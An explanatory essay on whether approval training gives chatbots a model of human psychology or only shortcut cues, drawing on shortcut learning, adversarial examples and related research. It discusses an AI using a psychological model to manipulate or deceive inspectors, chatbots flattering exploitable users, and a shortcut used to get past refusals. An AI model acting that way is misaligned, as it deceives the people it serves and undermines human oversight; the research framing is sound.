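# Shortcut learning and non-robust features as evidence against learned models of human psychology

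## Why would training against people produce a model of people?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the training data and on similar tests but fail when conditions change. Most research on it concerns systems that label images or answer questions about text, but it also matters for systems that learn from how people react to them. One argument predicts that such a system will develop an internal model of how people think. If shortcuts are as common in these systems as in others, the system may instead learn surface signs that a person will go along with it, and have little or no model of how people think.

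Suppose a chatbot has a million users, each of whom can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under every reply. The company that runs it turns each press into a number, the reward, and makes high-reward replies more likely by adjusting the chatbot's policy, the rule it follows in choosing what to say in each situation. This is an example of training against people, which means adjusting a policy so that people's responses (approval, choices, changes of belief) score higher, with the reward coming from those people or stand-ins for them. "Against" means only that the score depends on how people respond, not that the training is hostile.

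### The compression argument

The argument that a chatbot will learn some psychology, even though nobody sets out to teach it, starts from the fact that people react differently to the same words. Suppose two users paste in business plans and ask for an opinion. Anna thinks her plan is sound and wants encouragement before she meets with the bank. Ben suspects his has a flaw and wants someone to find it. Anna gives a warm reply a thumbs-up and Ben gives the same reply a thumbs-down, so the reward depends on what the user believes and wants as well as on the reply.

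A policy could in principle hold a separate rule for every combination of belief, wish, topic and reply. That list would be enormous, and most of the combinations would turn up once in training or never. But beliefs and wishes are a common cause of many reactions. The worry that makes Ben reject praise for his business plan will also make him reject vague reassurance about a contract. A policy that represents the worry once can work out both reactions, along with others that never came up in training. One compact model does the work of the long list, and the list gets longer with every new kind of user. Strong optimisation over many people should therefore favour the model. (Information theory puts numbers on this saving, and some theorists have tried to prove that a sufficiently general policy must contain a model of its surroundings.)

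Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His subject was pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of human text. Sutskever argued that to predict the next word well, a network has to compress the statistics of the text, and to compress them it has to capture whatever produced them. People produced them, and he thought a network could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from the text.

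This argument applies less directly to training on approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, than to pretraining. Pretraining penalizes a network for every wrong guess about what a person wrote next, whereas approval training penalizes it only when people dislike a reply, and one press of a button carries much less information about a person than a page of their writing.

### Manipulation and inspection

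The question matters because a system with a model of people could use it to win their approval. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) calls for more research on AI designs that work without such models. Its main example is a system that designs a mass transit network, which people inspect before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If it does model people, it may have designed the network partly to appeal to the inspectors, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

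The same worry applies to anything people would disapprove of if they noticed it. Hiding activity from people or manipulating them is "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans", because the model can help predict the mistakes people might make and the loopholes they might miss. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that information about people is hard to exclude, since a transit network exists for human passengers and even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. They call this the problem of implicit human models. The thumbs-up chatbot is a much clearer case than the puzzle, since its reward consists entirely of human reactions.

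In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed with Garrabrant that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But he thought it much less likely that anyone could succeed with systems that do very little of it, and he preferred to work on human oversight, about which he was more optimistic than Garrabrant. He also held that the amount of modelling depends mainly on the task, with physics requiring little and sales or marketing a lot, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. Garrabrant got him to soften this last point, because when people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, their judgements carry a lot of information about people into the system, even in physics. Either way, the chatbot does a lot of modelling, because its task is to please its users.

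### The cheaper pattern

All of this assumes that a model of people forms. The compression argument compares a compact model with a giant list of rules, but it leaves out a single crude pattern that is right often enough, which is shorter than both. Suppose that users who write "I've finally decided to" mostly want praise. A policy that praises them whenever the phrase appears collects much of the available reward by learning one association. That association earns reward from the start of training, whereas a half-built model of a mind may earn none. Once the policy has learned it, only the exceptions push the policy to learn more, and they may be too rare or too noisy to matter.

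The policy can also succeed without a full model of people, because it only needs to find one reply that each person will like, not predict their reaction to every possible reply. Some replies please nearly everyone. So a policy could become very good at winning people over while learning only surface cues of exploitability, which are observable signs, such as a phrase or a stated trait, that correlate with being easy to sway. The policy can use these cues without representing why they work.

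Networks do behave like this on other tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) gives the example of multiple-choice reading tests, where "all of the above" is often correct. Language models trained on such tests develop a strong bias towards choosing that option, even when it is wrong.

Astronomy is a harder case for the compression argument, where the compact common cause is a handful of equations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions were nearly perfect, but they found little sign of Newtonian mechanics when they tested how it extrapolated. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the failure, reports that this held even with 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such networks divide their data). The result shows that excellent prediction doesn't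 guarantee that a network has learned the underlying cause. It can't show that compression never produces the underlying cause, because it covers only one domain and a network about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Unlike the planet network, chatbots are pretrained on human writing before they are trained on approval. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained on human text and video was significantly more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. If pretraining has already produced a model of people, approval training only has to connect that model to the choice of reply, which might also be easy to learn. The shortcut argument is therefore stronger against the claim that approval training creates a model of people than against the claim that the finished chatbot contains one.

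### Three things a policy might hold

Part of the difficulty is that "a model of people" can mean quite different things. At least three are worth keeping apart:

- A cue tied to an action. The phrase appears and the policy applauds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a robot built this way. In the mirror test, a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognising itself if it looks in a mirror and then touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass the test and recognise nothing.
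- A statistical predictor of responses. This takes in the user's words and a possible reply, and gives the probability of a thumbs-up. It may combine thousands of cues and be extremely accurate without any part of it standing for a belief.
- A representation of beliefs and desires. Here some state inside the network stands for what this user takes to be true and what this user wants, separately from the words that revealed it, and the policy works out reactions from that state. If it also predicts new people in new situations, it is a general model of minds.

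Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models (the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them) comes from confusing two questions. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products, for example, gives correct answers to multiplication problems without multiplying. Comparing models with people is also complicated because psychologists disagree about how people attribute mental states. One proposal is that people sometimes map visible features directly onto mental attributes, which is fairly similar to what a predictor does.

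The distinction also changes how to read Kumar and Garrabrant. One of their examples of a human model is a statistical predictor, a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval. Such a predictor is enough to raise their worry about inspection. Their worry about manipulation depends on a "good psychological model", and a predictor of approval may or may not capture what they mean by that, such as the mistakes a person is likely to make.

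### Transfer and counterfactual tests

One way to find out what a policy has learned is to test it on people and situations that were not in its training. Any difference between the training situations and later ones is called a distribution shift. If the chatbot learned from office workers asking about their careers, a tester might try it on retired farmers asking about their wills. The applause cue would probably fail because the farmers use the phrase differently or not at all, whereas a representation of what the person wants should still work.

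In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in Centaur, a language model that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They trained Centaur to predict choices and did not reward it for swaying anyone, so it illustrates the test but is not a case of training against people. Their error score is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. Centaur did well on participants it had never seen. When they replaced the spaceship story in one training experiment with a story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.63 for the same language model without the extra training and 0.61 for a specialised psychological model. On a gambling task with a third option added, the scores were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.98, in the same order.

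New people are a much weaker test of a model than new situations. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and compared eight of them closely. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight looked nearly equal, with scores within 0.028 of each other. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the spread was 0.244, nearly nine times as wide.

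The counterfactual test takes one case at a time. The tester changes a person's mental state while keeping the wording almost fixed, or changes the wording while keeping the mental state fixed, and checks which of the two the system follows. In the classic example, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne then moves it under the couch. Sally will look on the table. If Anne instead moves the sandwich in plain view just before Sally goes out, almost every word of the story stays the same, but Sally will look under the couch. In the chatbot's case, a user might write "I've finally decided to quit, and I want to hear the objections" or "I've finally decided to quit, and I've heard the objections". A policy that relies on the opening phrase will praise the decision both times.

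Experiments on Centaur offer a rough analogy, though they change the task rather than the participant's mind. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions on four tasks, or replaced them with a false instruction always to answer "J". Centaur did worse than with the real instructions, but it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks, and Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues. Oh and Gobet ran a broader version with eight models of their own on 27 experiments. Their models also did well without the instructions, keeping 84% of their advantage over chance. But when Oh and Gobet also blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, leaving the format and the past choices, performance fell below chance. So patterns in past choices can't explain these models' overall accuracy, even if they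 explain some of it on particular tasks.

That rules out the crudest kind of cue, but it doesn't show that the model represents beliefs and desires, because a good statistical predictor also needs to know what participants saw. Oh and Gobet say that their models are not theories of cognition and don't explain how a choice comes about. Failures are ambiguous too, because altered test stories are often more complicated than the originals, as Hu and colleagues point out, so a system may fail at general reasoning rather than at reasoning about minds. A predictor trained on enough pairs like the two Sally stories can also pass through familiarity, so the useful pairs are those unlike anything in the training data. Such pairs are hard to write for a network trained on a large part of the internet.

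## What do neural networks rely on when a cheap cue is available?

Animals also take shortcuts, and the best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that answered questions by picking up cues from people. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten would ask, for example, for the date of the following Friday if the eighth of the month was a Tuesday, and Hans would tap his hoof eleven times. In 1904 a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no trickery.

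The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who wrote up the case in *Clever Hans*, then sent the spectators away, brought in other questioners, fitted the horse with blinders, and sometimes kept the answer from the person asking. Hans did well with strangers, so von Osten wasn't cheating. But Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst on another test, in which he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear without knowing the other's number. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw that they grew tense as the taps neared the right number and relaxed at the last one. Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed, and von Osten didn't know he was giving this signal.

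Hans could follow the signal without doing arithmetic or understanding why a person tenses up. The signal also worked with people he had never met, so his success with strangers was not evidence that he understood them. The cue became apparent only when the situation changed. Critics have pointed out that the proof has a gap because Pfungst never got Hans to give wrong answers by making the same movements on purpose, which would have been the equivalent of a counterfactual test.

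### Rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by which tests they pass. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The standard test uses new pictures with the same layout.

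- Some rules fail the standard test. "It's a star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. A rule that memorises the training pictures gets all of those right and then fails on new ones.
- Shortcuts pass the standard test and fail under distribution shift. One shortcut goes by position. Another counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars.
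- The intended rule goes by shape, and it still works when the stars and moons move or change size.

The network learned the position rule. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, it did no better than chance. The standard test couldn't reveal this, because position, pixel count and shape all give the same answers on it. The training pictures also fit all three rules, so nothing in them showed which one people intended. For the thumbs-up chatbot, the standard test is to try it on next week's users. A policy of praising every message that says "I've finally decided to" would pass, because those users come from the same population and ask the same sorts of questions.

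Researchers still run into this problem with ordinary datasets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) finds that classifiers for fake news and sarcasm in three languages rely on text length. Researchers usually train on 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, but length and label are linked in the same way in both parts, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. The paper recommends also testing on a second dataset and checking how much accuracy depends on length.

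### The pneumonia classifier

A medical example shows how large the effect can be. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They scored networks by the chance of ranking a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

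A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Since it did better on the mixture than on either part, it was probably using the hospital as a clue, which helps only when the X-rays come from more than one hospital. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the mixture.

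Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify each X-ray's hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Their most direct evidence comes from training sets that they built to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. With pneumonia at 5% in both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger cue made the network look much better on the standard test while it probably got worse elsewhere. (I say "probably" in the sense that the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so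 those scores are imprecise.)

Geirhos and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say this classifier makes reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Knowing the hospital can't help rank patients within Indiana, yet the classifier scored 0.815 there, well above chance. It had probably learned something about both pneumonia and hospitals, and the standard test combined the two into one score that made it look better at detecting pneumonia than it was. A chatbot trained on approval could likewise learn some real psychology along with many shortcut cues.

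A test under distribution shift, such as testing a network at a new hospital, exposes a shortcut only if the shift makes the cue unreliable. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may detect the tubes instead. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

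### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), a well-known study of shortcuts in vision, tested people and convolutional networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

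For several years this experiment was the standard evidence that networks recognise objects by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the "texture" in these pictures had an advantage because it also carried colour and bits of shape, and filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A more basic objection is that a conflict between two cues shows only which one the network favours, and the network may still depend heavily on the other when it classifies ordinary photographs.

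Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to also break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained for people and for six of the networks they tested.

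| | Parameters (millions) | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 29 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| ViT | 87 | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP | 87 | 96% | 76% | 95% |

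The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing reduced the texture in the pictures, but only 28% when shuffling disrupted the local shapes. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling adds artificial edges, and some of the newer networks may have trained on similarly altered pictures. But the gap is large enough to change the account of which cue the older network used. The network still differed from people, who kept 76% of their accuracy on the same shuffled pictures.

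Burgert and colleagues also found that the cue a network relies on most depends on the subject matter. The same type of network relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where texture is largely what identifies a field or a housing estate. In those cases, texture may be a good guide to the label and therefore not a shortcut.

### Does scale remove shortcuts?

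The table provides little evidence that a network's size explains how well it did. Both versions of ResNet-50 have the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy when the local shapes were removed. EfficientNet is slightly larger than either and did worst. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people, while a ViT with the same number of parameters did not. All of these networks are small by current standards, though, so the comparison doesn't show what a thousandfold increase in size would do.

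More data doesn't automatically help either. Geirhos and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that shortcuts remain available when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude, because many of them reflect how the world is. Cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show cows on grass. The extra photographs help if enough of them show cows in other places, such as beaches. Similarly, if nearly all chatbot users want praise, data from a million more of them will mostly add examples of people who want praise.

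### Word overlap in language

Language models before ChatGPT also used shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied the task of deciding whether a first sentence implies a second. They suspected that systems classified the second sentence as implied whenever all its words appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

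Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for Natural Language Inference Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under one, the answer is yes if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. Under the other, the answer is yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit within the first. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs.

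BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on the standard test for the task. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the rules gave the right answer. Where they gave the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, while guessing would have scored 50%. Crowdworkers also found the sentences hard, averaging 76%. But they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were evidently not using the overlap rule.

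The training data explains a good deal of this. It contained 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, only the first sentence had a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle these by keeping the overlap rule and adding another simple rule, which is to answer "no" whenever the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks. So the exceptions may teach a network a second shortcut instead of the intended rule.

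BERT also seems to have had the knowledge it needed. Other research had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. Yet it got 0% on pairs that swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had learned the grammar in pretraining, but that the later training never showed it how grammar mattered for the task. This suggests that a chatbot could likewise acquire a model of people in pretraining and not use it, because its policy follows a cue instead.

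### Shortcuts in newer language models

BERT is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so its HANS scores don't predict theirs. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a current model could score well partly because the examples were in its training data. More recent work has looked for other shortcuts.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate the grammatical form of a sentence with its subject area. If most geography questions in the training data share one sentence pattern, a model can treat that pattern as a sign of geography and perform worse when it appears with another subject. The researchers also used this dependence to get past models' refusals, so a shortcut can create a security vulnerability as well as errors. They call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models were trained on the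 dataset that contains the correlation. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews several related findings. De Leeuw and colleagues (2025) gave models arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols and found that they fell back on learned associations instead of reasoning abstractly. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent private ones, and that the gap was related to how likely a model was to generate the training examples itself. This looks more like memorisation than a shortcut, since the advantage disappears on new problems of the same kind. Chen and colleagues (2026) greatly raised accuracy with extra training on artificial causal problems. They did not investigate whether the models had learned to reason about causes or had found a shortcut,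 so their result leaves the same uncertainty as BERT's 84%.

These findings make it hard to argue that shortcuts were a defect only of small, early networks, but they don't measure how often the strongest current models use them.

### When networks learn the intended rule

Geirhos and colleagues adapt an old maxim from animal psychology to argue that we shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. This is sensible advice about the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that the network learned the shortcut. They also say that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

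Retraining experiments support that. In the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures went by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original network. The objections to the cue-conflict pictures apply to this figure too, but such a large change suggests that the original network was capable of using shape and that its training did little to encourage this.

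McCoy and colleagues did something similar with language. They added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, and BERT's scores rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. BERT might have just memorised the sentence patterns, so they repeated the training with some patterns left out. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not imply that the artists saw the authors, and BERT's accuracy on such sentences rose from 8% to 84% even though the added examples contained none of them. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passives where the implication holds, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The added examples still included many passives where the answer was no, so BERT may have learned to answer no to any passive. McCoy and colleagues also used another research group's sentences, which made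 comparisons and had different vocabulary. On those where the overlap rule fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

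## What are non-robust features, and do people respond to them?

A person can see a hospital's metal marker or a repeated word once someone points it out. Networks also use patterns that people can't make out even when they look for them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a network go wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a famous one, a photograph of a panda. Each pixel changes by less than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, and the network then labels the panda a gibbon.

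To make such a picture, an attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in those directions and repeats, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up.

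An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different design or different training pictures. Random defects would not easily explain this, because they should differ between separately trained networks.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by patterns in the pictures themselves. Their definitions use a task with two labels, for example cat (+1) and dog (−1). A feature is any function f that takes a picture x and returns a number. It might measure how furry the animal looks, or it might be some statistic of the pixels that nobody has a name for. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that features are comparable. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

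E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here y is the picture's true label, E is the average over all the labelled pictures the task might produce, and ρ is some positive number. If f is positive on average for cats and negative on average for dogs, then y · f(x) is positive on average for both, so the overall average is positive too.

A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change to each picture:

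E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The new symbols are δ, a change to the pixels; Δ(x), the set of changes allowed for picture x, such as those below a certain size; and γ, another positive number. "Min" means the test uses the allowed change that most weakens the feature's link to the label. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, because small changes can reverse that link.

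Suppose furriness scores 0.8 on the first formula, and allowed changes can lower its score by at most 0.1. Its worst-case score is 0.7, so it is robust. Now suppose a faint pixel pattern scores 0.3, but an allowed change can lower its score by 0.5. Its worst-case score is −0.2, so it then points to the wrong label.

Ordinary training gives weight to both the robust feature and the faint, non-robust pattern, since both improve accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training makes the most damaging change allowed to each picture before the network learns from it, which makes the faint pattern too unreliable to be useful.

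Non-robust features and shortcuts overlap, but they aren't the same. The position rule for telling stars from moons is a shortcut, but it is robust to tiny pixel changes, which can't move a star across the picture. A faint pixel pattern can be non-robust without being a shortcut, since it might predict the label in every new collection of photographs and still flip when someone deliberately alters it. Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a human-centred problem because the network is using real regularities, which count as fragile only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

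### Training on altered pictures

Researchers cannot directly delete the non-robust features from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they took a different picture at random and changed its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last internal layer as the original. They then gave it the original's label. As a result, the features that the adversarially trained network uses were correlated with the labels, while the other features came from the random pictures and should not have helped a network predict the labels.

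They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It did well on normal test pictures and resisted attack fairly well, though its training included no adversarial examples. When they used an ordinary network as the filter, the new network did well on normal pictures but had almost no resistance to attack. So a network's weakness to attack depends at least partly on what is in its training pictures.

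Their other experiment is more surprising. They took, for example, a picture of a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to every picture in the training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other they gave all pictures of the same class the same new label, so every dog became a "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. The table shows accuracy on normal test pictures, including those from Restricted ImageNet, a set with nine broad classes of animal.

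| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels fixed by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either set. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that the alterations strengthened. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. This can't explain the accuracy with fixed labels, because a network that had learned from visible shapes that dogs are "cats" would have labeled normal dogs as cats and got nearly everything wrong. The network was right on 64.4% of the Restricted ImageNet pictures, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though it could also have learned from visible shapes.

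This also helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those pictures, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that don't transfer, and networks can't learn to classify normal pictures from those.

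### Are they real features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* does not explain why people miss such informative patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to take in a pattern spread over a whole image. It accepts that the patterns help predict labels and don't just come from noise in one training set.

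In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) think this standard is too low, because a meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a cat would also predict "cat". They propose that a real feature should be useful for several kinds of learning, and they tested four. One was ordinary training on labels. In the other three, which use no labels, the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

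On CIFAR-10, pictures with only robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while pictures with only non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Those non-robust features came from a network trained on labels, but the ones Li and colleagues extracted from a contrastive network also worked poorly with other methods. A new contrastive network reached 60% accuracy with them, a network trained on labels reached 19%, and the other two methods reached 10% and 14%, which is close to guessing. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly to networks that had learned in another way.

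Li and colleagues also doubt that training on the filtered "robust" pictures is enough to make a network robust. They repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a more reliable attack. A network trained on the filtered pictures got about 82% of unaltered test pictures right, but only 12% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255.

The result with mislabelled pictures still holds, since the networks in that experiment did learn to classify normal photographs. Li and colleagues add that the patterns are specific to a kind of training. Chatbots go through at least two kinds, pretraining and approval training. If the image results carry over to chatbots, approval training could teach them cues that weren't useful in pretraining, but nobody has shown this with these methods.

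### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in how networks store features, which they define as directions in a network's internal activity. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold up to 20 features without overlap, or more if they overlap slightly. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely occur together. When one does occur, it slightly activates the features it overlaps with, and the network learns to suppress activity that falls below a threshold.

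An attacker can get past the threshold by changing many features slightly at once. Suppose the network's "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "cat", and the threshold removes it. Raising all fifty by 0.1 adds 0.5, which may be enough to change the label. The change looks like noise to a person because the fifty features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

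Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer, the networks represented more features and mostly became easier to attack. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell. These experiments showed cause and effect in both directions. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training seemed to reduce superposition, because there is no known way to control superposition directly in a realistic network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used a second network to break the classifier's activity down into separate features, and took smaller errors in that network as a sign of less superposition.

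They also argue that a new network can learn from the mislabelled pictures because the alteration that makes a network classify a dog as a cat activates a mixture of features that networks really use.

If Gorton and Lewis are right, an adversarial example doesn't show that a network lacks the concept people wanted it to learn. The network could have a good "cat" feature that other features interfere with. Likewise, if a meaningless string of characters made a chatbot flatter its users, that would not prove that the chatbot lacks a representation of what users want.

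In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to join this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of artificial network with 100 features, 30 strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). The weak ones stood for non-robust features because a small change can swamp them. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training removed none at two of those levels.

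The design makes this close match fairly likely. The network's error depends on squared differences, so a weak feature counts about 900 times less than a strong one, and ignoring it barely increases the error. In photographs, by contrast, the non-robust features are useful enough to support 64.4% accuracy even when shapes are misleading. The two accounts are compatible, but the evidence that they fit together comes only from artificial networks.

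### Adversarial images shown to people

If people had similar weaknesses, a system trained against them could sway them with patterns they don't notice. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 participants for such weaknesses. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then altered pictures to fool all ten networks at once. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, so people could see them, but they didn't generally change what the picture showed. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

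People make more mistakes with any degraded picture, so the control pictures had the same alteration turned upside down. Most participants did worse with the upright alteration, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, people picked the label that the alteration favoured, which loss of quality alone can't explain.

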